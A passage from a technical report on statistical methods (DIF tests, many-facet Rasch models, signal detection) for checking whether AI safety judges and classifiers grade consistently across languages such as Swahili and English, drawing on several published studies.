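DIF does not prove that an item is unfair. In the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 school test questions and concluded that many of the words associated with DIF reflect topics the tests were meant to cover. A rubric criterion could likewise show DIF even if the judge reads every answer correctly. This would happen to a referral criterion if a chatbot added a referral to nearly every Swahili answer,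 whatever else was wrong with the answer.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the odds of a "yes" in two groups at each level of total score, then combines the comparisons. In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) applied this existing statistical method to questions on tests. Here is an invented example with 200 answers in each language.

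| Answers | English "yes" | English "no" | Swahili "yes" | Swahili "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| High total score | 80 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

Among the low-scoring answers, the odds of a "yes" are 40/60 in English and 25/75 in Swahili, so the odds ratio is 2. Among the high-scoring answers it is 2.15. The common odds ratio is a weighted combination of the two:

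common odds ratio = Σ(English yes × Swahili no / n) / Σ(Swahili yes × English no / n)

Here, n is the number of answers at that level in both languages together. This gives

(40 × 75/200 + 80 × 35/200) / (25 × 60/200 + 65 × 20/200) = 29/14 ≈ 2.07

ETS converts the result to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which gives −1.71. In an exam, a negative delta means the question favours the reference group. In this rubric, a "yes" records a fault, so a negative delta means the judge is more lenient on the Swahili answers.

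ETS sorts items into three classes by the size of delta, ignoring its sign, and by statistical significance. Maeda and Lu give the rules:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta is below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | Delta is at least 1 and significantly different from 0, but is below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1 |
| C, large | Delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

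If the judge marks a criterion "yes" half the time in English, class B starts when the Swahili rate differs by about 10 percentage points, and class C when it differs by about 15.

The example's delta of 1.71 is large enough for class C, but the criterion belongs in class B because the estimate is too uncertain. The standard error is 0.53, so delta is 3.3 standard errors from 0 but only 1.4 standard errors from 1. Class C requires a distance of 1.64 standard errors from 1, based on a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 150 answers instead of 100 at each level in each language, the same percentages would be just enough for class C.

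A criterion in class A or B may still have a large difference between languages that the sample was too small to establish. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

### When the same cases appear in both languages

The standard error of 0.53 assumes that the English and Swahili answers are unrelated. If the 200 Swahili answers are translations of the 200 English ones, this assumption is wrong, and the usual test loses information by ignoring the pairing.

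Suppose the judge changed its mark on 38 of the 200 cases, 34 of them from "yes" in English to "no" in Swahili and four the other way. The counts in the table could be the same, and delta would still be −1.71. But the standard error would fall to about 0.34, because much of the variation between answers is common to both versions and cancels out. This would put the criterion in class C. A tester can estimate this standard error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole cases, keeping the two versions of each case together.

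Each pair also needs a single total score, such as the average of its English and Swahili totals. Otherwise a case could count as low-scoring in one language and high-scoring in the other.

The tester could instead compare the pairs directly by dividing the 34 changes in one direction by the four in the other. This gives an odds ratio of 8.5 from the same verdicts that gave 2.07. The paired odds ratio is larger because it compares each case only with its own translation, while the Mantel-Haenszel estimate averages over cases that differ within each score level. The ETS classes were designed for the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, so applying them to the paired odds ratio would exaggerate the DIF.

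Many rubrics use graded scores instead of yes/no answers. For these, the tester can subtract an item's average English score from its average Swahili score at each level of total score, then average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more Swahili cases. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluates this measure and several alternatives. Maeda and Lu divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores and start class B at 0.17 and class C at 0.25.

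### Differences that change along the scale

In the worked example, the odds ratio is about the same for low-scoring and high-scoring answers. This is uniform DIF. With non-uniform DIF, the size or even the direction of the difference depends on how harmful the case is. The judge might be stricter in Swahili on mild answers and more lenient on serious ones:

| Answers | English "yes" | Swahili "yes" |
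|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 25 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| High total score | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio here is exactly 1, and delta is 0, because the 15-point differences cancel. This judge would still flag more of the mild Swahili answers and miss more of the serious ones.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log odds of a "yes" as

b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × Swahili + b₃ × score × Swahili

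where "Swahili" is 1 for a Swahili answer and 0 for an English one. The tester fits the model with only the score, then adds the language term, then the interaction between score and language. If the language term improves the fit, there is uniform DIF. If the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In the table above, the interaction is 3.3 standard errors from zero. In the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example it is only 0.2 standard errors from zero, so uniform DIF describes those answers well.

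*A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) shows how to use this approach for both yes/no and graded items. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* demonstrates the lordif software on data from New Zealand and Brazil. The software can flag an item based on either statistical significance or the increase in R², a measure of how much the language terms improve prediction. With thousands of cases, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so R² is usually more useful.

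### Comparing item curves

Lord's chi-square test compares an item's whole curve in the two languages. The tester fits a curve for each criterion in each language, with a threshold and a slope. After putting both languages on one scale, the tester measures how far apart the two curves are, relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. If the errors in the threshold and the slope are uncorrelated, the formula is

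chi-square = (threshold difference)² / (sum of its two variances) + (slope difference)² / (sum of its two variances)

Suppose a criterion's threshold is 0.5 in English and 1.1 in Swahili, each with a standard error of 0.2. Its slope is 1.2 in English and 0.8 in Swahili, each with a standard error of 0.15. Chi-square is then 0.36/0.08 + 0.16/0.045, or about 8.1, which exceeds the 5% cutoff of 5.99. The errors in the threshold and slope estimates are usually correlated, so the full formula includes their covariance.

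Lord's test can detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF, but it depends on the curves fitting the data. Mantel-Haenszel needs no fitted curves and is better at finding uniform DIF. Simulations in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014) confirmed this advantage, although they compared Mantel-Haenszel with a curve-based likelihood-ratio test, not Lord's test.

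Mantel-Haenszel is a good first check for a safety rubric because its results are easy to explain and it has established categories for the size of DIF. The tester should add logistic regression because non-uniform DIF is plausible when a judge understands one language less well.

### Anchors and the shift that matching hides

All three tests depend on identifying equally harmful cases. Matching on the total score has a serious weakness because the total comes from the same judge whose consistency is being tested.

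The Rasch model shows what goes wrong. Suppose criteria A and B have thresholds a and b, and consider only answers for which the judge says "yes" to exactly one of them. The odds that it is A rather than B are

exp(harm − a) / exp(harm − b) = exp(b − a)

Latent harm cancels, so testers can match answers on the total without knowing how harmful they are. But a shift that affects every criterion equally also cancels. If both thresholds are 2 units higher in Swahili, b − a stays the same. The matched answers look identical in the two languages, and the tests find no DIF, although the judge is far more lenient in Swahili. DIF analysis therefore can't measure how strict the judge is overall.

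The same problem can make the tests flag the wrong item. Suppose three of the four thresholds rise by 1 unit in Swahili and the fourth stays the same. The verdicts would fit equally well with a 1-unit rise in all four thresholds combined with the fourth criterion becoming stricter relative to the others. A tester who matches on the total may well flag the fourth criterion, the only one that didn't change.

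The tester chooses anchors, which are items assumed to work alike in both languages, and measures every other item against them. *Anchor Point Selection* warns that real data can't show whether the choice was right. If an anchor itself has DIF, the tests wrongly flag more of the other items.

Purification is a common way to choose anchors. The tester matches on the full total, flags the items with DIF and removes them from the total, then tests every item again with the new total. The tester repeats this until the set of flagged items stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that such methods implicitly assume that a reasonably large set of items is free of DIF. Zwick's 2012 review found that purification helps when most DIF runs in one direction but can make detection worse when it runs equally in both. Zwick still recommends it if the tester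 doesn't know which pattern to expect.

Purification works poorly for a safety rubric with four or five criteria, because removing two leaves only two or three to match on. It is better to have bilingual people rate how harmful each case is and to match on their ratings. This removes the circularity, provided that the raters apply the same standard in both languages.

### How common DIF is in translated tests

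In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for DIF in two translated tests of language models. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages, on subjects such as medicine and business, to 103 models. The models answered questions that have a correct answer, and none acted as a judge.

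Dhar and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty in each language. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages as anchors, then tested the rest for differences from English. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions had significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on the multiple-choice test, at 69%, while the other five languages ranged from 21 to 27%. On the mathematics test, Swahili and Telugu shared the highest rate, at 63%.

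The shifts were also large, averaging 1.14 logits (units of log odds) in mathematics and 1.50 on the multiple-choice test. These averages correspond to deltas of about 2.7 and 3.5, using the conversion of 1 logit to 2.35 delta units in Winsteps' software manual, *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*. By comparison, Maeda and Lu found a delta of at least 1 between girls and boys in only about 6% of school questions. However, the averages for language models are somewhat too high because they ignore the direction of each shift, so random errors add to them instead of cancelling out.

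Dhar and colleagues show that items shift by different amounts, and they conclude that the instability belongs to specific items and is not inherent to a language. But the anchors remove any shift common to all items before the test begins, so the analysis can't rule out language-wide effects.

The effect of subject matter is also unclear. The order of questions from easiest to hardest was more similar across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest rate of significant DIF on the multiple-choice test, at 45%, and humanities questions had the lowest, at 24%. This study therefore doesn't give safety testers good reason to assume that technical criteria will translate well.

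### A model of safety in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed DIF analysis in AI safety, with 61 chatbot configurations as the students and 315 prompts in ten languages as the items. A safe response plays the part of a correct answer:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General safety | Chatbot |
| δ | Difference in safety from English | Chatbot and language |
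| β | Difficulty in English | Prompt |
| γ | Overall difficulty of the language | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe chatbots | Prompt |

The term τ represents differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose θ is 1, β is −1, α is 1 and all other terms, including τ, are zero. The chatbot then responds safely 88% of the time. If τ is 2 in Swahili, the rate in Swahili falls to 50%, even though the chatbot is no less safe in Swahili generally.

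The item gaps appear to be more than noise. Zhang and colleagues estimated them separately from two halves of the data, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90. They also tested the model on responses they had left out when fitting it. With τ in the formula, the model gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ.

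### Choosing anchors when nothing is free of DIF

Adding a constant to every τ in a language and subtracting it from γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues needed anchors, which are prompts that work the same way in all ten languages. Purification failed because no prompt with a useful level of difficulty met that requirement.

They instead kept the prompts with safe-response rates between 5% and 95%, calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. The model pulls τ strongly towards zero for these anchors without fixing it at zero. For the other prompts, it pulls small gaps towards zero but allows large ones when the data support them.

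These anchors are better than the alternatives but far from perfect. In a separate check with logistic regression, the anchors had non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine languages other than English, compared with 5.6 for the other candidate prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the selection method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

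| Prompts with DIF | Equal numbers harder and easier | All harder | Mix resembling the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half of the prompts became harder together, the method did worse than picking anchors at random. This result illustrates the circularity problem, in which the unchanged items look unusual once enough others shift together. The last column is less reassuring than it seems because the researchers took its mix of gaps from estimates that already depended on their anchors.

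Mantel-Haenszel, the standard ETS method, worked poorly on these data. It gave no result for about 32% of the prompt-language combinations because some score levels had too few responses, and almost every prompt fell in ETS size class C. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the method only to check the order of the prompts, which agreed weakly with the order from Lord's chi-square (a rank correlation of 0.24). Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of students per group, but Zhang and colleagues had only 61 chatbot configurations.

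### Results by language

English was the least safe language overall and for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Overall failure rates were lower outside English, but 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in each of the other seven languages. The average absolute value of τ, which measures the size of the gap in either direction, was largest in Javanese (0.89), followed by Korean (0.78). Swahili had the second-highest share of harder prompts, but its average gap was 0.60, close to those of Arabic and Thai.

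The list of the most extreme prompts also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps for two different reference languages shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but too few to treat any one list as definitive.

The largest gaps were concentrated in theft, weapons and other physical harms, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that physical concepts may transfer less well between languages. The evidence for theft depends largely on a single prompt, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. The average gap for theft among the top 100 is 4.0, but leaving out those seven reduces it to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination.

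### Translation errors and cultural gaps

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the item gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured it with four automatic metrics, whose average correlation with τ was about −0.10. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation explained, 0.01. They also asked native speakers to rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found an even weaker correlation of −0.01.

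Translation errors may still matter, because these figures describe the whole set. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to affect a correlation much, but the average τ was 0.58 for these translations and 0.13 for good ones. The automatic metrics also agreed only weakly with the native speakers, with average correlations from 0.09 in Chinese to 0.29 in Bengali, and this noise makes translation quality look less important than it is.

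Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme gaps in the natively rated languages, compared with about two expected by chance. In the Bengali version of the theft prompt, the translator had misread a slang term, so the request no longer described a crime. Chatbots that answered it helpfully may have counted as unsafe for responding to a harmless question, a problem that calls for correcting the test rather than the chatbot.

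Native speakers also examined 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and extreme gaps. They identified a cultural or conceptual difference in 12 of them. Some of these mentioned American institutions or identity documents with no local equivalent. In five of the 12, the wording was accurate but seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language.

Zhang and colleagues call cultural gaps a plausible contributing factor, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They don't report how often native speakers would find such gaps in well-translated prompts with small τ. If that rate were also around 40%, the gaps would not explain the differences in τ. The other 18 prompts remain unexplained.

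### One judge for every language

Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots, not judges. They used GPT-5.2 to grade the responses in every language, and their formula has no term for the judge. If GPT-5.2 were more lenient on all Swahili responses, γ would include the difference and Swahili would look like a safer language. If it misread only the Swahili responses to one prompt, the error would appear in that prompt's τ.

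Two human evaluators labelled 30 responses per language to check the judge. Average kappa was 0.96 in English and 1.0 in Swahili. But native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages, including Swahili. The Swahili result is weak evidence that the judge understands Swahili, because translation can remove the differences in tone that a judge might miss. Kappa was lower in the three languages checked by native speakers, between 0.73 and 0.80, but samples of 30 are too small to show whether this difference is real.

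Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 responses. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of the responses to prompts with the 100 largest gaps, and on 9.8% of the rest. Across all prompts, the correlation between gap size and disagreement was only 0.10. They conclude that judge disagreement doesn't explain most of the item gaps.

That conclusion is sound, but the judges may still share a bias. If all three miss the same Swahili euphemism, they will agree on the wrong verdict. Detecting such an error requires an outside standard, such as verdicts from fluent Swahili speakers.

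### What a DIF study of judges needs

*LLM Judges as Raters* comes closest to such a study, although it concerns essay marking. All twelve of its raters scored the same 977 essays three times. The paper then compared how severely the judges marked two collections of essays, one from Brazil's national exam and one from American schools, and flagged five of 11 judges for marking differently relative to human raters. However, changing only the rubric's structure shifted several judges' severity by as much, so a test across languages should keep that structure fixed.

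If a study of safety judges treats criteria as the items, it needs many cases. Suppose the judge marks a criterion "yes" for 60% of English answers and 45% of Swahili ones. The study needs about 170 unrelated answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the answers are translated copies and the judge changes its mark on 19% of them, as in the paired example above, about 64 pairs are enough. Both figures are minimums for one criterion, before any matching on total score or correction for multiple tests.

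If the items are individual cases, a researcher would need about 64 distinct judges to detect a 15-point difference on one case, even with each judge reading both versions. Running the same model at several temperatures doesn't help much. In Zhang and colleagues' data, two configurations of one chatbot differed in general safety by 0.04 on average, while configurations of different chatbots with similar failure rates differed by 0.47. So with current numbers of judges, researchers can test criteria for DIF far more reliably than individual cases.

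Testing many items also produces false alarms. With four criteria and nine languages there are 36 tests, and at the 5% level a perfectly consistent judge has about an 84% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Dhar and colleagues control these false alarms with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each, 0.05 × 1/36 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/36 for the next, and so on. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit and flags that item and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged items should then be false alarms.

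Some of the necessary data may already exist. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of rubric language and clause structure in judges of Korean support dialogues, released its rubric items, boundary cases and individual verdicts. Researchers could use records like these to test each criterion for DIF without running the judges again.

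## Measuring how strict a judge is in each language

DIF analysis can't detect a judge that becomes more lenient by the same amount on every criterion in Swahili, so the tester has to measure strictness directly. Educational testers use the many-facet Rasch model to measure how strict human examiners are, and a chapter published by the Council of Europe explains how to apply it to the marking of writing.

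### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic Rasch model has two terms, harm and threshold. The many-facet version splits the threshold into parts, or facets. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives the equation for people, items and raters. With a case in place of the person and a criterion in place of the item, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = case − criterion − judge − step k

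The left side is the log odds that the judge gives a score of k rather than k − 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Case | The latent harm of the case |
| Criterion | How much harm it takes to score highly on this criterion |
| Judge | How much more harm this judge needs than the average judge |
| Step k | How much more harm it takes to move from score k − 1 to score k |

Suppose a judge scores answers about paracetamol on one criterion as 0 (no fault), 1 (minor fault) or 2 (serious fault). The model's terms are 1 for the answer's harm, 0.2 for the criterion, 0.3 for the judge, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the two steps. The log odds are then 1 for a score of 1 over 0, and 0 for a score of 2 over 1, so the probabilities of scores 0, 1 and 2 are 16%, 42% and 42%. If the judge's term were 0.8, the probability of a 2 would fall to 27%. Yes/no criteria have only one step, which the model sets to zero.

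Researchers usually call the judge term "severity", but its meaning depends on what a high score stands for. Cong and colleagues gave high scores to good summaries, so their most severe judges are the harshest. Sachdeva and Boudol instead gave high scores to hateful comments, so their most severe models flag the fewest comments. This report uses "strictness" to mean how readily a judge labels content "unsafe", with a positive number meaning a stricter judge. For scores that rise with harm, strictness is severity with its sign reversed.

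### Adding language to the model

To measure strictness in each language, the tester adds a term for each combination of judge and language:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = case − criterion + strictness + language shift − step k

The shift is zero in English. If it is −0.5 in Swahili, the judge is 0.5 logits more lenient there.

The tester has to specify whether the case or the policy changes language. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* kept Korean support dialogues fixed and switched only the policy, a rubric, between Korean and English. Six judges changed about 11% of their verdicts on affirmative criteria and 15 to 16% on criteria with a negation, condition or exception. The rubric's effect depended on the language of the case. Using a Korean rubric instead of an English one lowered average agreement between judges (kappa) by 0.13 on short Korean cases and by 0.20 on their English counterparts. These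 figures suggest that a full model needs separate shifts for the language of the case, the language of the policy, and the combination of the two, but they do not show whether the judges became stricter.

The tester also has to fit all the languages in one model. A Winsteps tutorial explains that the usual convention sets the average judge to 0 logits. Suppose three judges have strictness of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in English, and each is 1 logit more lenient in Swahili. If the tester fits a separate model for each language, the estimates will be 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in both, and they won't show that the judges are more lenient in Swahili.

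A single model avoids this by assuming that each case and its translated copy have the same latent harm, which the verdicts alone cannot confirm. Suppose the model estimates Swahili shifts of −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 for three judges. If the translator made the Swahili copies 0.5 logits milder on average, the true shifts are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. This error changes the average shift but not the differences between judges, so back-translation and similar checks are essential for claims about judges in general, and less so for comparing one judge with another.

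Not every judge has to read every case. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* notes that the software can handle missing combinations, so an expensive judge could read only a sample, as long as other judges read some of the same cases.

### What a shift does to verdicts

A shift of 0.5 logits multiplies the odds of an "unsafe" verdict by about 1.65. Its effect on the probability depends on the case.

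| Case | Original P(unsafe) | P(unsafe) when 0.5 logits stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Borderline | 50% | 62% |
| Clear violation | 95.3% | 97.1% |

Most live messages are harmless, so even a small change for harmless cases would add many false alarms. Among 100,000 harmless messages, false alarms would rise from about 4,700 to 7,600.

### A shifted threshold or lost discrimination

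A judge that misses more violations in one language may have a higher threshold there, or it may be worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

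c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A judge's hit rate is the share of violating cases it flags. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge with a higher d′ is better at telling violating cases from non-violating ones, and a judge with a higher c is more lenient.

A small safety classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows why both rates matter. It missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, or about 13 and 63 of the 284 harmful responses in each language. Across all 17 languages in the test, its false-alarm rate was about 6%. If that was also the rate in English, the Hindi result could come from either of two very different changes:

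| | Missed harm | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 6% | 3.24 | −0.07 |
| Hindi, if only the threshold moved | 22.2% | 0.7% | 3.24 | 0.85 |
| Hindi, if only discrimination fell | 22.2% | 26% | 1.40 | −0.07 |

If only the threshold moved, the developer could correct it by flagging Hindi responses at a lower score. If discrimination fell, a lower threshold would catch more violations but raise the false alarm rate above 26%, so the classifier would need better training in Hindi.

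Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to chatbots' refusals, not to judges. They gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives. The type of prompt had a larger effect on c than on d′ (partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.29 for c and 0.08 for d′). If judges respond similarly, a policy translated with softer wording would mainly move the threshold.

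The many-facet Rasch model gives every judge the same slope, so a loss of discrimination (the ability to separate harmful from harmless cases) can look like a change in strictness. For example, halving the slope in Swahili lowers the flag rate for cases two units above the threshold from 88% to 73%, which would appear in the model as 1 logit of leniency. For cases two units below the threshold, it would appear as 1 logit of extra strictness. The tester should therefore include both harmful and harmless cases and estimate the shift separately for each. Similar shifts suggest that the threshold moved, while opposite shifts suggest that discrimination fell.

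A judge can also reverse a rule, which makes it look strict on good answers and lenient on bad ones. One negated Korean rule in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* required the counsellor not to finish "without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then marked the rule as violated.

A preference for one answer word can also look like strictness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, checks for this by asking each question in reversed form, so that "no" means what "yes" meant before. For a judge, the tester could ask "Is this unsafe?" and then "Is this safe?" If the estimated thresholds are 0.9 and 0.3 after recoding the answers, the judge's threshold is their average, 0.6, and a preference for "no" raises it by 0.3 on the first question and lowers it by 0.3 on the second. An opposite word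 such as "safe" is better than a negation because judges had trouble with negated Korean rules.

### Strictness in 23 languages

The closest direct evidence on strictness by language comes from Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score, on professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less text online tended to score higher. On a 1-to-5 scale, the prompted judges' average scores for the same content differed by up to about half a point between languages.

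The prompted judges were given a rubric in the same language as the case, so the language of the rubric and the language of the case changed together. But the reward models had no rubric and showed an even stronger pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web text and its average score. Changing the language of the case is evidently enough to shift the scores.

The standard check for reward models, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher, did not reveal this difference in strictness. On safety questions, Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cutoff for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, a difference of 1.9 logits. Two newer prompted judges also had large acceptance gaps on safety questions (20 points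 for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 for Qwen3-32B), though neither is among the strongest models today.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the higher scores as leniency, but they scored only the worse answer in each pair. A judge that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones would also give bad answers higher scores, because its scores for the two would move closer together. Skywork-LLaMA's accuracy on safety pairs fell from 93% in English to 79% in Arabic, so this probably explains part of the pattern. Scoring the better answers as well would help settle the question, since leniency alone should raise both sets of scores.

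### Language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol show how to estimate strictness against an outside standard. They took 70 social media comments with more than 200 human ratings each, and fixed each comment's hatefulness and each survey question's difficulty at the values estimated from people. They fitted only the strictness of nine language models and the steps between their scores.

All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. GPT-5.4 was the least strict, at 0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 was the strictest, at 1.27. If GPT-5.4 has an even chance of scoring a comment one category higher, Llama 3.3 has about a 75% chance of doing so. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less strict (correlation of −0.52).

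A single strictness value hid some differences between questions. The models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall strictness predicted, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

Those last three questions also had disordered categories. On a working scale, each step up takes more harm than the one before, so "strongly agree" takes more than "agree". If the step from 0 to 1 is at 1 and the step from 1 to 2 is at −1, a case with a net harm of 0 has a 42% chance of scoring 0, a 16% chance of scoring 1 and a 42% chance of scoring 2. The middle score is not the most likely one at any level of harm. The models' ratings still agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so high agreement does not show that a rating scale works. A tester can repair the scale by merging neighbouring categories,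 but should use the same categories in every language.

Sachdeva and Boudol then tested for differential rater functioning, in which a rater's strictness changes with the conditions or with the group a case concerns. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less strict, though the change was statistically significant for only four. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, or 0.27 and 0.61 logits. Question order alone could therefore produce a shift of 0.5 logits between languages, so the tester should keep the order fixed.

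Strictness also depended on whom a comment targeted. It shifted significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models were stricter on comments about Muslims than their overall strictness predicted, and most were more lenient on comments about gay people.

The comments were largely in English, so the study does not show how language affects strictness. The same test would work with language in place of the target group. The tester would need cases on a common scale of harm, either from translated copies or from bilingual people who rate cases in both languages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 logits, the tester would need a single yes/no verdict on each version of roughly 425 translated pairs if the judge flags typical cases about 18% or 82% of the time. About 250 pairs would be enough if all the cases were borderline, but it would take about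 1,300 if the judge flagged cases 5% or 95% of the time.

### Essay judges in Portuguese and English

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay markers, counts a judge as stricter if it gives lower marks. It measured strictness on 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays, using 110,571 calls to 12 judges, and fixed its hypotheses before collecting data.

On the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it. Every judge's marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed this 219-point range. On the English essays, the judges' average marks spanned 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

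Strictness also varied with the quality of the essay. In two of the four English essay sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, while one set showed the reverse. A single correction for strictness can't remove this variation.

Halo, in which an overall impression affects the score on every criterion, was harder to establish. The planned comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained people, but the two groups marked different essays on different criteria. When judges and people marked the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the cheaper judges. Halo matters for a language test because several scores based on one impression contain less information than the Rasch model assumes, so the model's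 standard errors are too small. Resampling whole cases, as the audit did with essays, gives more realistic standard errors.

Strictness changed each time the audit compared two versions of a model:

| Change of version | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
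| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes have no common direction, so a tester can't predict whether an update will make a judge stricter. If a provider updates a judge after the English test and before the Swahili one, the effect of the update could look like an effect of language. The audit nearly had this problem when the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English tests. Re-marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays. A safety tester could re-mark a similar fixed set in each language, since an update may not affect all languages equally.

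Judges' strictness relative to human markers differed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. The audit cannot show how much of that difference comes from language, because the two collections also differ in their writers, genres, rubrics, mark scales and human markers. To find out, researchers could translate each collection into the other language and have every judge mark all four sets. Comparing the two versions of the same essays would show the effect of language, and comparing the two collections within one language would show the effect of the other differences.

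Rewording the rubric also changed the ranking of judges by strictness, slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rankings before and after) and considerably in English (0.56). This is another reason to test at least two wordings in each language.

### What remains after adjusting for strictness

Correcting for strictness often leaves much of the error. In the essay audit, using 100 human-marked essays to correct each judge's average reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Zhou and colleagues gave each language its own correction, which closed 61% of the gap in acceptance rates on average. After centring, 19% of the remaining variation in scores came from particular answers scoring unusually high or low in particular languages.

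Cong and colleagues offer a way to find such cases. They fitted many-facet Rasch models to human and machine ratings of news summaries, then measured how far each rating was from the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 62% chance of "unsafe" and the judge's rating is "safe", the difference is 0.62. They call the average size of these differences residual hardness.

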